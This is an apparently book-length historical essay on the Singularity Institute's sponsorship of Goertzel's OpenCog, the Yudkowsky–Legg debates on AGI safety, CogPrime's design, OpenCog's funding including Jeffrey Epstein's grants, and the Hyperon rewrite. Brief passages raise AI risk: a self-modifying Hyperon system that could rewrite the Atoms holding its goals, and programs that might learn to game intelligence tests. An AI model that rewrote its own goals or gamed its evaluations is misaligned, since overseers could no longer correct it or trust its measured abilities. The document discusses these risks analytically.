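When Yudkowsky published that rule in September 2008, the Singularity Institute was paying programmers to work on OpenCog, Goertzel's next AGI project. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Institute, and Goertzel had the title of Director of Research. OpenCog was open-source, so anyone could read, use and add to its code.

### Two engineers and an announcement

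For years, Goertzel had wanted charitable money for his research. In December 2004 he complained in an e-mail to SL4, *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, that paying for AGI research out of Novamente's consulting income was "*massively* too sluggish" (Goertzel, 2004). He hoped to revive the company's non-profit side, which he had been working on with a colleague, David Hart.

Three years later, the Singularity Institute provided some money. A rough first draft of a plan, dated 9 January 2008, listed OpenCog and research fellowships as the Institute's core research projects. It allotted research $188,000 of a $391,000 budget, with no separate figure for OpenCog. According to *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki, the Institute began that month to fund Gustavo Gama, a full-time systems programmer, and Joel Pitt, a part-time AI developer. Tyler Emerson, the Institute's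 executive director, named the same two people when he announced OpenCog to supporters on 28 February. These sources are good evidence from the time for the payments, but not for their size.

*February 2008 Update* (Emerson, 2008) presented OpenCog as a long-term initiative to develop "beneficial" AGI. Goertzel would lead it, with management help from Hart, by then the Institute's Director of Open Source Projects. Novamente was the other founding sponsor and contributed mainly staff.

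The announcement briefly discussed safety. Emerson wrote that OpenCog's early software would "fall extremely short of AGI", so the deeper ethical questions would arise in practice only later, even if the project was a great success. He said the Institute's staff were already working on these questions. He also mentioned Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about reward in 2002 and was about to give a paper on the ethics of open-source AGI at a conference in Memphis. Hibbard thought a broad community of developers could provide oversight that a small, closed team could not. Emerson also saw "obvious risks" in open source as the software became more intelligent.

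Emerson was surely right that the first version of OpenCog wouldn't be dangerous. But putting off the hard questions is riskier for an open-source project than for a private one, because if the software ever became dangerous, the Institute couldn't take back the published code, even if it stopped funding the project.

Outsiders could watch the work. That spring, in *OpenCog Planet Blog, GSoC post, new lists, daily reports to opencog-dev*, "dave" (presumably David Hart) told the other developers that Goertzel had agreed to let their daily progress reports go into a public archive. Pitt had volunteered to write two blog posts a week.

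### Google's students

In its Summer of Code programme, Google pays students to write open-source software under mentors from the projects they join. In 2008 it paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and on OpenBiomind, a related toolkit for analysing biological data.

Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), a report from inside the project, describes Filip Maric's work as the most dramatic success. Maric rewrote the core of a program that works out the grammar of English sentences. His version treated each possible connection between two words as either true or false, and used a general-purpose logic solver to find the combinations that the grammar allows. It found the best analyses faster than the old method, but needed a couple more months of work. Another student, Cesar Maracondes, made a lot of progress in moving Probabilistic Logic Networks from a proprietary codebase, presumably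 Novamente's, into OpenCog. Google paid Maracondes, and Pitt, a programmer paid by the Institute, mentored him.

The students in 2009 worked under the Institute's name. On Google's page for that year's programme, *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute describes itself as a non-profit that develops safe AI software and raises awareness of the dangers and benefits of AGI. It adds that it organises its applied research "under the umbrella of The Open Cognition Project". The Institute thus presented OpenCog as the applied half of its own research, a much closer relationship than giving a grant to an outside project.

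Google's page lists eight student projects for 2009. One student planned to connect OpenCog's language software to its virtual dogs so that the dogs could understand simple sentences about their surroundings. Another wanted to extend MOSES, a method for evolving programs that came from Novamente, to neural networks. None of the eight projects was about safety, although OpenCog's stated goals included "tools and protocols for AGI safety". Students with one summer to finish something useful might understandably have avoided the subject. But their work served OpenCog's main long-term goal, the "acceleration" of beneficial AGI, much more directly than it served safety.

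### The Director of Research

Goertzel had his title by January 2008, when it appeared in the draft plan, and perhaps earlier. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography of him, which seems to predate the virtual pets, also includes the title, but somebody may have added it to an old text.

It is also unclear when he stopped being Director of Research. The Alignment Forum's entry on him mentions only 2008, but he still held the title when he spoke at the Institute's Singularity Summit in October 2009. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the Institute's finances, reproduces a list of its 2009 talks, with his lecture on virtual pets and robot children directly above Yudkowsky's on "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks".

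Goertzel officially directed the Institute's research division while also running Novamente and Biomind. Given what Yudkowsky was publishing, it is hard to believe that Goertzel directed his work. The Institute and Novamente shared people. Bruce Klein, listed in the draft plan as the Institute's Director of Outreach, used a Novamente e-mail address to send the SL4 invitation to the 2008 Summit (Klein 2008, *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*). Goertzel and Yudkowsky were on good enough terms to speak at the same event at Santa Clara University in January 2008.

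### "Only the mob of them is dangerous"

On 28 September 2008, Yudkowsky published *Above-Average AI Scientists*, an essay about people trying to build AGI. He recalled meeting a man who ran a funded AGI project at a major corporation, with better credentials, more experience and much more computing power than Yudkowsky had. Over lunch, Yudkowsky learned that the man was a creationist. He thought that nobody who believed this about the origin of human intelligence could know enough about thinking to build an artificial intelligence. He concluded that "there was no test you needed to pass" to start an AGI project.

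Yudkowsky rated the typical speaker or guest at an AGI conference as an above-average scientist, but well below the leading names in mainstream AI. He argued that brilliant people like John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had attempted general intelligence in the early days because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008 people of that ability did know, so they worked on other things, and AGI attracted those who didn't. Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions and didn't mention Goertzel, but readers could easily have thought of him, because he was one of the lead organisers of that year's AGI conference in Memphis.

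Yudkowsky didn't consider these researchers evil, but he wrote that "only the mob of them is dangerous", because a community can learn from its members' partial successes and accumulate tricks that work. He compared this to natural selection, which produced human intelligence by keeping lucky successes, without understanding anything. A community that did the same might produce an AI with about as little control over the result as natural selection had.

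OpenCog was designed to let a community of researchers put their programs on a common platform, combine them with other people's and keep whatever worked better. Hibbard saw the large number of contributors as a safeguard, while Yudkowsky saw such a group as the main danger. Yet Yudkowsky's essay doesn't mention that his own institute was paying for a project of this kind.

One commenter thought Yudkowsky overrated individual brilliance, because most useful inventions come from many small improvements by fairly ordinary people. This commenter expected AGI to grow gradually out of services like Google's search engine, without a precise theory of self-improvement. Another replied that the best programmers and mathematicians may be fifty times as productive as the weakest. The first commenter's view would make the mob more worrying, because it implies that the mob could build AGI without a theory.

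### Legg's reply, and Goertzel's

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* followed two days later. Shane Legg had objected that Friendliness would take longer to solve than AGI, and Yudkowsky replied that the two problems can't be separated in this way. He described Friendly AI as the AGI problem with most of the possible solutions crossed out because they are unstable. He wrote that "Do the right thing" is "not a module" and that "it is the AI".

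This reply conflicts with Emerson's reassurance about OpenCog. If engineers could add safety later, it would make sense to build a weak system first and deal with the ethics when it got stronger. But if Yudkowsky was right, a team that designs its system without a theory of Friendliness may have to start again, though its early work would still help anyone who didn't care about safety.

Legg objected that Yudkowsky's group was one of many, and that it was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, so it would probably come second and its work would have little effect on the future. Most AI researchers Legg talked to thought that worrying about the safety of AGI was "nuts". If one of them was going to switch on a superintelligent machine anyway, Legg preferred a machine that would probably kill everyone to a machine that almost certainly would. His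 advice was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that a plan known to have even a 1% chance of a good outcome already counts as a design for Friendly AI, though a poor one. He would use it if disaster were otherwise 99.9% certain, since a 1% chance of survival is ten times better than 0.1%. But he asked how anyone could know that a plan had even that chance, and suspected wishful thinking. This is a strong reply to anyone who builds an AI first and hopes it turns out well, but it doesn't quite answer Legg's main point, because neither Legg nor Nesov could decide whether the other AI projects went ahead.

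Legg's argument could have been used to defend the sponsorship. If somebody else was likely to build the first AGI, the Institute might do more good by influencing a practical project than by perfecting a theory alone. But there is little sign that its money bought influence over OpenCog's design. Neither Emerson's announcement nor OpenCog's description of its sponsors mentions safety conditions.

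Goertzel also commented on the essay, as "Ben G". He didn't discuss the money, but his comment explains how he could be comfortable working with the Institute. He thought Yudkowsky was making an ordinary choice sound strange, since plenty of academics do "theoretical AI research" because they want to understand the issues before they write code. He was glad some people worked on theory and others on practice, though he doubted theory alone would produce the big breakthroughs. If one came from a practical project ("like, say, oh, the OpenCogPrime team"), he said, Yudkowsky and others who had thought deeply about Friendliness would be "extremely well positioned" to advise on what to do next.

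This friendly division of labour depends on the builders recognising the breakthrough, stopping, and asking for advice while the system is still weak enough to control. In 2003 Goertzel himself had predicted a "semi-hard takeoff", which might leave little time for that. Yudkowsky's complaint was that builders go ahead before they understand what they are building.

### "If Novamente should ever cross the finish line"

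Yudkowsky had once been much blunter about Goertzel's work. According to a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site the Institute founded in 2009, he wrote in January 2005 that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die." He added that if he didn't believe this, he would be working for Goertzel "this instant". Goertzel had made his appeal for charitable funding only a few weeks earlier, which may have prompted the remark, but there is no firm evidence of a link.

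The remark is harsh, but it implies that Yudkowsky took Novamente seriously in 2005, since he would hardly have considered joining a project he thought was sure to fail. By about 2010 he sounded much more dismissive. When the commenter asked how the Institute could have made Goertzel its research director, Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel were each "convinced the other is mostly harmless". Another commenter asked whether he meant that Goertzel had a sane attitude to the risks or that he wouldn't succeed. Yudkowsky said he meant the latter, "wholly perceived impotence".

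The two statements are consistent, since Yudkowsky could believe that a working Novamente would kill everyone and also that it would never work. But then the case for tolerating the project, let alone funding its successor, depends on the chance of success being extremely small. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 and success would kill six billion people, the number Yudkowsky used in his essays, the expected number of deaths would still be 600,000. An organisation that exists to prevent such a disaster needs a better reason to fund such a project than that it will probably fail.

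In 2013 or 2014, after the Institute had become MIRI, a critic cited the 2005 remark as an example of MIRI's "baseless insinuations" that its competitors would destroy the world. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf, probably its executive director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, said that there was "nothing special about Goertzel here". The respondent said that AGI is an extremely powerful weapon and Friendly AI is extremely difficult, and that MIRI had spent hundreds of pages arguing this. He compared the warning to the physicist Leo Szilard pointing out that a nuclear chain reaction could be enormously destructive. The critic was not persuaded, and recalled how software companies had spread fear about one another's operating systems.

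The remark does not seem to have been a personal attack, since Yudkowsky had come to judge his own 1997 designs just as severely. The comparison with Szilard is weaker, because physicists could test the idea of a chain reaction by counting the neutrons released when a uranium atom splits, but nobody had a similar measurement for predicting what a finished Novamente would do.

### Why the Institute did it

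The official reason, according to Emerson's announcement, was to help develop beneficial AGI in the open. Yudkowsky mentioned a less idealistic one while the sponsorship was still running. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (6 December 2008), he argued that people's stated reason for rejecting an idea is often not their real one. If they object that he lacks a PhD, for example, getting one won't change their minds. Eric Drexler had spent six years working out the technical details of his nanotechnology and earning a doctorate for it, and as far as Yudkowsky knew, the critics who had demanded this were no more convinced.

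LessWrong commenters later quoted a passage, apparently from the original version of this essay, that applies the idea to the Institute. Some people had refused to support an organisation that didn't develop code, so the Institute began sponsoring OpenCog, and "nothing changes". Others had complained that Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials, so the Institute made "Professor Ben Goertzel" its Director of Research, and again nothing changed. Having famous supporters did seem to help. These included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sat on the board, and the investor Peter Thiel, who gave $125,000 in 2007.

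This is a complaint about the results, so it doesn't prove that the Institute sponsored OpenCog mainly to look credible. But it fits with Yudkowsky's remark that AGI researchers gave credit mainly for code. OpenCog let the Institute have a coding project while he still refused to write code himself.

Yudkowsky later put the responsibility on Emerson. In a LessWrong comment, probably from December 2012, he objected to someone calling Goertzel a former researcher at the Institute. He wrote that Goertzel "never received any salary from us" and had long opposed its ideas. According to Yudkowsky, Emerson had once thought it would be good to fund one of Goertzel's projects, "but that's it". When another commenter mentioned the title of Director of Research, Yudkowsky said he was now willing to call that a mistake on Emerson's part.

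This is one man's recollection from about four years later, after Goertzel had publicly attacked the Institute's views. The point about salary is plausible, because the records from 2008 list payments to Gama and Pitt but none to Goertzel. "That's it" is less plausible, because the Institute used Goertzel's title in public for almost two years and told Google that OpenCog was the home of its applied research. Emerson may well have had the idea, but by 2009 the sponsorship was much more than one director's favour to a friend.

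The arrangement had puzzled LessWrong readers for some time. The commenter who quoted the "finish line" remark had just found Goertzel's memoir of Webmind, in which the thinking machine is almost finished when the money runs out. He joked that Goertzel must have caused the stock market crash, since everybody was still alive. More seriously, he asked how the Institute could persuade anyone to stop building an AGI when its own research director was helping Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher at Xiamen University, build one with a Chinese government grant.

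When nobody from the Institute replied at first, the commenter concluded that the appointment was probably a compromise in an internal power struggle, with terms that had to stay secret. His only evidence was the silence, which could equally mean that people were embarrassed or busy. Yudkowsky then gave his "mostly harmless" answer. The commenter asked whether the Chinese money had changed his mind, and Yudkowsky replied that de Garis was about a hundred times more harmless than Goertzel. Other readers thought it sensible to have a contact among AGI researchers, or suggested that Goertzel's position might reduce the money he could raise for risky projects elsewhere. But nobody from the Institute answered the commenter's question about whether people would believe its warnings that AGI was a grave danger if an AGI builder was in charge of its research.

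### The end of the support

The Institute probably stopped funding OpenCog some time after the winter of 2008–09, when OpenCog still listed it as a sponsor, or perhaps earlier if the list was out of date. The Institute's name was on the 2009 Summer of Code projects, but Google paid those students, so the projects aren't evidence that the Institute was still paying anyone itself.

It is also uncertain why the Institute withdrew. Its finances may have played a part. According to *SIAI*, 2008 was the only year from 2002 to 2009 in which the Institute spent more than it took in, and in 2009 it reported a theft of $118,803, almost a third of the budget in the January 2008 draft. It also started a Visiting Fellows Program in 2009, which brought in students to write papers and give talks on subjects such as machine ethics and arms control. This was much closer to the research Yudkowsky wanted than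 a shared platform for AGI code. His disappointment over credibility may have been another reason not to continue.

Goertzel stayed on as an adviser, and OpenCog found other funding. He had nominally directed the institute's research until a year before he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* in October 2010, in which he rejected its central argument.

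## OpenCog since 2008: design, money and results

OpenCog is a framework that programmers can use to build many kinds of AI. Goertzel's group mainly wanted to use it to build one mind, which they first called OpenCogPrime and later CogPrime. He regarded its design as the one he had been refining since about 1996, before he started Webmind.

In October 2010 Goertzel estimated that the group had implemented perhaps 40% of the design. They had chosen most of that 40% because Novamente's customers could use it, and he warned that 40% of a brain doesn't do 40% of what a brain does. In *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012), he thought it plausible that a complete version, once tuned and tested, would reach human-level intelligence.

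### One memory, several ways of learning

CogPrime keeps its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network of Atoms (nodes and links) inherited from Novamente. A link can join any number of Atoms, including other links. For example, CogPrime can store that Mary thinks the ball is in the box by using one link to connect the ball to the box and a second to connect Mary to the first link. In an ordinary graph, where links join only pairs of nodes, programmers would have to add extra nodes to represent this and treat them specially in every search.

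Goertzel thought that different kinds of knowledge need different learning methods, but that each method should be able to use the others' results.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | CogPrime's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Balls roll | PLN, which reasons with probabilities |
| Skills | How to fetch a ball | Hill climbing for easy skills, MOSES for hard ones |
| Events | What happened in yesterday's game | A simulated world inside the program |
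| Sensations | What a ball looks like | A deep-learning system, such as one called DeSTIN |
| Goals | Please the owner | Goals stored as facts, which compete for attention |
| Attention | Which of these matters now | ECAN |

### An economy of attention

A network with millions of Atoms allows far more steps of reasoning than a computer could try, so CogPrime needs a way to choose among them. It uses Economic Attention Networks (ECAN), which developed from Novamente's two currencies: short-term importance for processing time and long-term importance for a place in memory. *Economic Attention Networks*, a 2009 paper by Ikle', Pitt and colleagues, gives the equations.

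The total amount of each currency normally stays the same. In every cycle, Atoms pay rent to a central bank, which pays wages to Atoms that some process has found useful. Important Atoms then pass some of their short-term importance along "Hebbian links" to other Atoms that tend to be important at the same time. (The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that brain cells which are active together become better connected.)

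An Atom's rent depends on its importance, *s*, and on the highest importance that any Atom has recently had, *M*:

rent = basic rate × ln(20*s* / *M*) / 2

Atoms with less than a twentieth of *M* pay nothing.

This example of one cycle uses invented numbers and the published rent formula, but simplifies the wages and the spreading. A virtual dog has been thinking about its food bowl when its owner picks up a ball, and a reasoning process uses the ball to predict what will happen next. The basic rate is 10 and *M* is 100. The ball passes a fifth of its importance to a stick through a Hebbian link.

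| Atom | Start | Rent | Wages | Passed along the link | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food bowl | 100 | −15.0 | 0 | 0 | 85.0 |
| Ball | 40 | −10.4 | +32.3 | −12.4 | 49.5 |
| Stick | 20 | −6.9 | 0 | +12.4 | 25.5 |
| Garden gate | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 165 | −32.3 | +32.3 | 0 | 165.0 |

The most important Atoms belong to the "attentional focus", the system's version of what a person has in mind at a given moment. If the focus begins at an importance of 25, the stick has just entered it, although no process has used the stick yet. The dog can now easily think of sticks if thinking about balls doesn't help. The food bowl still has the highest importance, but it will keep losing importance until something uses it. It will do so rather slowly, because the loss depends on the logarithm of importance, so the bowl loses 15% of its importance while the stick loses 35%.

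Long-term importance follows similar equations. The group also planned to turn lasting patterns of attention into knowledge. If the same few Atoms kept becoming important together, the system would create a new node to represent them, and PLN could then reason about that node.

Ikle' and colleagues tested ECAN as a memory. They stored a set of patterns, gave the system damaged copies and checked whether it recovered the originals. In these preliminary experiments it could store about as many patterns as a Hopfield net, a simple kind of neural network from the early 1980s, with the same number of nodes and links, but only if each pattern fitted inside the attentional focus. They gave no figures, saving them for a later publication. They also published a proof that importance settles under certain settings, but it covers only a single Atom and leaves out the spreading of importance between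 Atoms, which is the most interesting part of the system.

So ECAN probably works as a memory. But CogPrime needs it mainly to choose what to think about, and a memory test doesn't measure how well it chooses. *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) calls the method a "crude but cheap approximation" of the best way to allocate attention, which would take far too long to compute.

### Drives

An AI that chooses its own actions also needs motives. *OpenPsi*, by Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, bases its model of emotion on part of a theory by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner. In this theory, a mind has several needs that it must keep satisfying, including competence, the sense that it can do what it tries to do. The mind feels distress when a need grows and pleasure when the need shrinks, and it learns which actions lead to each. Its needs also affect how it thinks in general. For example, a robot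 that has failed five times to open a door might give up and practise something easier.

The team used OpenPsi to control a virtual robot in a video game. This is a reasonable way to make a character seem to have moods, but it leaves open which needs an AI should have. In *CogPrime Overview*, Goertzel claimed that an AGI with a "commonsensically ethical goal system" and careful reasoning should reliably behave much more ethically than any human. He took for granted that programmers can supply such a goal system and that it will last, though he had doubted both in a 2002 argument with Yudkowsky.

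### Cognitive synergy

Many AI researchers had built programs for reasoning, learning or vision. Goertzel thought these had not led to general intelligence because nobody had combined them in the right way. He called the missing ingredient "cognitive synergy" and described it as the "secret sauce". It meant that when one method gets stuck, another that works on a different kind of knowledge should be able to help quickly enough to be useful.

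The last chapter of the group's book on CogPrime describes how a robot could respond to the instruction "Build me something surprising out of blocks." The robot might consider an arch. It can't determine by reasoning whether the arch would stand, so it tries the arch in its internal simulation, where the arch falls over. MOSES then evolves other ways of stacking the blocks, and some of them work. PLN infers that the ones that work all have wide bases, so MOSES can skip every plan with a narrow base, and in this way each method saves another a long search.

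In 2009, Ikle' and colleagues described a simpler case with only two methods. PLN chooses its next reasoning step, favoring important Atoms. If the step is useful, the Atoms involved gain importance. ECAN spreads some of this importance to related Atoms, and PLN chooses again. The team thought it "intuitively clear" that this would help, and made systematic experiments a future priority.

The theory needed those experiments, and they wouldn't be very hard to design. A researcher could give PLN the same hundred problems twice, once with ECAN guiding its steps and once with the steps chosen at random, allow the same computing time, and count how many it solves. If it solved 60 with ECAN and 55 without, the synergy would be real but too small to be the key ingredient.

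Later papers mostly restate the hypothesis. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) proposes that synergy "may serve as a foundation" for AGI. *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Ke and colleagues, 2013) offers "a qualitative argument" that the complete design would work. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines synergy mathematically, which makes it easier to measure but does not measure it. The paper concedes that its arguments about CogPrime, by then also called PrimeAGI, are "somewhat 'hand-wavy'".

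Goertzel answered such complaints with essentially the same argument as the one about 40% of a brain. If intelligence emerges only from the whole system, an unfinished one can't be expected to show much of it. That may be true of human-level intelligence, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a test for PLN and ECAN, since both existed and the benefit was supposed to show up in ordinary reasoning.

*CogPrime Overview* also lists 14 claims and suggests that readers who accept them all should probably accept the approach. The claims range from the general importance of synergy to the suitability of PLN, MOSES and ECAN for their particular jobs. Someone who is 90% sure of each claim, and thinks they are independent, should be only 23% sure that all 14 are true. The claims aren't independent, though, and a team could replace a part that failed. But synergy would be hard to replace, because the rest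 of the design depends on it.

### The price of a toddler

Goertzel finished a draft of the book in October 2010 and estimated the cost of building the system. He wanted ten AI programmers, five more to make OpenCog run efficiently on many machines, five people for robotics and five for virtual worlds. With testers, managers and other support staff, plus Pennachin and himself, the team came to 33 people. At an average of $130,000 each, they would cost about $4.3 million a year, or $5 million with computers and an office.

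He bet that this team could build an "AGI toddler" in five years for $25 million, though it might take only three years, or as many as seven or eight. He thought $10 million could be enough if the team worked outside the United States and hired more people locally. After the toddler, he expected to go on to build minds that were more capable and in some ways very unlike ours.

Goertzel was asking for slightly more than the roughly $21 million that Webmind had raised without building a thinking machine. The request was not outrageous for a start-up, and he would have spent the money better this time, since his plan included no salespeople and he had a decade of experience. His five-year estimate was still a guess, because by his own account the design contained several unsolved problems, each big enough for a doctoral thesis.

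Goertzel had talked to several people who liked the project and could easily afford to fund it, but they weren't confident enough that it would work. He thought he needed a demonstration that would shock the world as Sputnik had in 1957, but he needed the money to build it. He also thought the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 didn't help, because investors who believed the forecast wouldn't start to care until about 2025.

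### Hong Kong

Meanwhile, OpenCog was funded with smaller sums. In 2010 Novamente was still paying for a little of the work through its contracts, and graduate students at Xiamen University in China were using OpenCog to control a robot. Goertzel also expected to be able to pay a handful of people full-time for two years.

OpenCog's largest public funding came from Hong Kong, where Ben Goertzel lived for much of the 2010s. The government's Innovation and Technology Fund paid for three projects led by Gino Yu at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Joel Pitt, whom the Singularity Institute had paid to work on OpenCog in 2008, was one of the researchers who went there. One project aimed to build a simple general intelligence in a video game world. Another was meant to let toy robots learn, communicate, form emotional bonds with their owners and develop their own personalities.

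The three projects received at least HK$8.9 million, or about US$1.14 million, between 2010 and 2016. That would have paid for about seven months of the cheapest version of Goertzel's plan.

The fund required an industry sponsor to pay 10% of each project's cost, and Novamente was the sponsor. For the toy robots, the government's share was $342,000 and Novamente's was $38,000. Novamente's share was difficult to cover, and in 2011 Goertzel asked Jeffrey Epstein for help with it, writing, "I really can't afford $10K personally right now."

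### Epstein's grants

Epstein had already paid for Goertzel's research post in New Mexico with a $100,000 grant after Webmind closed. The New York Times reported the grant in 2019, citing Goertzel's résumé. By 2011 Epstein had served about 13 months in a Florida jail on prostitution-related charges, one of which involved a minor.

The later payments became public in January 2026, when the US Department of Justice released millions of pages of files on Epstein. Mycroft's investigation for the South China Morning Post, *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million*, found that Epstein provided at least $113,000 for OpenCog between 2010 and 2015. The money went through the non-profit Humanity+ to Novamente, according to Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026). If the government paid the other 90% of the three projects, Novamente's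 share was about $127,000. Epstein's money could have covered nearly nine-tenths of that share, and each dollar from him could bring in nine dollars of public money.

In 2015, new publicity about Epstein's sexual abuse of girls led his assistant to put a payment on hold "due to the current environment". Goertzel wrote back that he had seen the "utterly idiotic negative publicity". He suggested that the allegations were "made up by greedy people seeking money and fame", or perhaps concerned "reasonably mature people who mutually consented at the time". Epstein approved $25,000 the same day, according to *Islander bankrolled by Epstein on and off for nearly two decades* (2026), an article in Goertzel's local newspaper, The Beachcomber. Mycroft reported that no evidence connects Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

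In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel responded that he deeply regrets the relationship. He writes that he believed Epstein's claim that political enemies had framed him, and "failed to do the due diligence". He says he met Epstein only in offices, and that Epstein never tried to control the research. He also argues that hardly anyone would pay for AGI research in those years, which left scientists like him dependent on eccentric rich people. The lack of funding explains why he asked Epstein for money, but not why he dismissed the allegations without looking into them.

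Goertzel puts the total at about $360,000 and writes that about $100,000 of it came after Epstein's sentencing in 2008. His own list of payments has the same total, but only $100,000 of it, from 2001, comes before 2008, and about $260,000 is listed for 2009 to 2016. The list is probably more reliable, since he reconstructed most of it from the released e-mails. It includes about $50,000 in 2009 so that he could spend six months on the book about CogPrime, and $2,000 that Epstein donated to the Singularity Institute for a videographer.

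Epstein supported AI partly for the prestige. His publicists put out so many press releases about it that people congratulated Goertzel on a windfall he hadn't received. Goertzel now says Epstein was using scientists like him to launder his own reputation.

### Games, robots and missing tests

In 2009 Iklé and colleagues described OpenCog as "still at an experimental stage". People had used it to analyse language statistically, draw probabilistic conclusions and control characters in virtual worlds, most famously virtual dogs. The Hong Kong projects extended this work to game characters with drives and to toy robots.

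The most famous machine associated with Goertzel is Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong. He was the company's chief scientist and led the team that wrote Sophia's software. Sophia became a celebrity as the first robot with a country's citizenship, but this is no evidence of how well it thinks, since an expressive face and some prepared answers can make a robot seem much more intelligent than it is.

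OpenCog's developers also worked with biological data. Google had paid students to improve the OpenBiomind toolkit, and in 2015 Epstein gave $30,000 for the analysis of public medical datasets for research on longevity. Goertzel's team spent some time setting up servers for this work at a school in the Virgin Islands, but never used them because, he says, the school's system administrator was incompetent.

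These projects show that other programmers could use OpenCog for quite different things. They are much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because the programmers chose each task and a specialised program might have done just as well. Deb Roy asked in 2008 what results put the virtual dogs ahead of similar attempts, and the same question applies to the robots and game characters.

Goertzel did think about how to measure progress. *CogPrime Overview* suggests that a human-level AI should be able to pass as a human in conversation, graduate from an online university or publish original science. But these tests suit a finished system, and a team partway through needs one it can pass or fail next year. Goertzel came closer to this when he adapted children's IQ tests for AIs and robots. Epstein liked the idea, but nobody funded it. Goertzel now says that modern language models would pass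 the test, though he doesn't regard them as AGI. He also says he was already worried at the time that programs might learn to game it.

Other academics seem to have made little use of the published work. The university's website lists 8 citations in the Scopus database for *OpenPsi* and 15 for the 2013 paper on CogPrime. The book, *Engineering General Intelligence*, may have had more readers. In October 2010 Goertzel expected it to appear in 2011, but its two volumes came out in 2014. His forecast of an AI with a toddler's abilities within five years assumed money that he didn't get, so it would be unfair to judge him by the 2015 date. But the design was further from ready than he had thought. Within about ten years, his colleagues wanted to rebuild almost all of the software.

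### Why the developers started again

By about 2020, OpenCog had become difficult to scale up and use. Meanwhile, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had transformed the rest of AI. Two OpenCog developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, connected it to Torch, a popular deep-learning library. The two programs could work together, but OpenCog was so much slower than Torch that the combination was inefficient.

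*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that some of the developers decided to build instead. It keeps the AtomSpace and the main ideas about the mind, but almost all of the code is new. Goertzel's teams had already rewritten Webmind's core in 1999 and replaced its Java agents after 2001, and both times they blamed the software and kept the theory. According to *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021), people went on using the old code, "OpenCog Classic", for practical work while part of the community built Hyperon.

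Hyperon's main novelty is a programming language called MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. (Goertzel likes the fact that *metta* is also the Buddhist term for loving-kindness.) Potapov gives an example in which a programmer puts three facts into the AtomSpace:

```
(Sam is a frog)
(Tom is a cat)
(Sophia is a robot)
```

The programmer then asks for every fact that fits the pattern `($x is a robot)`, where `$x` can stand for anything, and requests the answer in the form `(I know $x the robot)`. Only the third fact fits, so the program returns `(I know Sophia the robot)`.

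A conventional database could do this too, but a MeTTa program is itself made of Atoms and is stored in the same AtomSpace as the facts. One MeTTa program can therefore search for another, reason about it and rewrite it. In most systems, the rules of reasoning are written in a language like Python, where the system's own reasoning can't easily access them. The team wanted Hyperon to be able to examine and improve all of its rules.

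This makes self-modification part of the basic design, whereas Webmind was supposed to start modifying itself after years of teaching. It also makes Yudkowsky's old question more pressing, because an AI that can rewrite any Atom can rewrite the Atoms that hold its goals.

Goertzel had his own misgivings about the language. He had concluded in the 1990s that serious AGI researchers should resist inventing programming languages, because they tend to find 30 years later that they have spent their careers on them. He thinks this time is different because the team has already built several systems and knows what it needs. That is a fair point, though having built several systems could also be a sign of how much the earlier ones left to do.

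### Tokens and language models

Hyperon's funding is connected with cryptocurrency. In 2017 Goertzel co-founded SingularityNET, a platform on which AI programs can offer their services to people and one another. It raised money by selling its own digital tokens, and it runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. This suited Goertzel, who had wanted decentralised control of AI since the 1990s. The team designed Hyperon to run on SingularityNET's network. SingularityNET now belongs to the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, which Goertzel leads and which has its own token.

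This gave Goertzel a source of money that didn't depend on contracts or a few rich donors, but he evidently still wanted more funding. He joked in 2023 that if he had thought of inventing Bitcoin, Hyperon would be "a far better funded project".

The team has published a formal definition of MeTTa, and its website links to code that anyone can download. The ASI Alliance has put a program called OmegaClaw on GitHub. In the recorded debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira discusses OmegaClaw with Goertzel as a practical example of alignment.

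By the time Hyperon took shape, large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text, could do much of what Goertzel had hoped to teach a baby mind, such as holding conversations, writing programs and answering questions about almost anything. Goertzel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that human-level AGI would "defy achievement" by systems centred on LLMs, because such intelligence has too many interdependent parts for so simple a design. They still wanted to use LLMs, and *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a "Neural Space" through which a MeTTa program can query an outside neural network much as it searches the AtomSpace. PLN could also guide the retraining of a language model.

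For example, a Hyperon system could use a language model to list ten possible causes of a disease, then PLN to check them against a gene database. This division of labour is sensible because language models contain a lot of knowledge but sometimes produce false statements. It also brings back the problem of measuring synergy, because if the system finds the right cause, somebody has to check whether the language model would have found it alone.

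Goertzel still expected the hybrid approach to win. In a May press release, the AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026), he said that bigger language models alone won't reach full human-level intelligence, and that serious people in the field know this. He co-founded that conference series for people who want other approaches, so the researchers he hears from may not be typical of the field.

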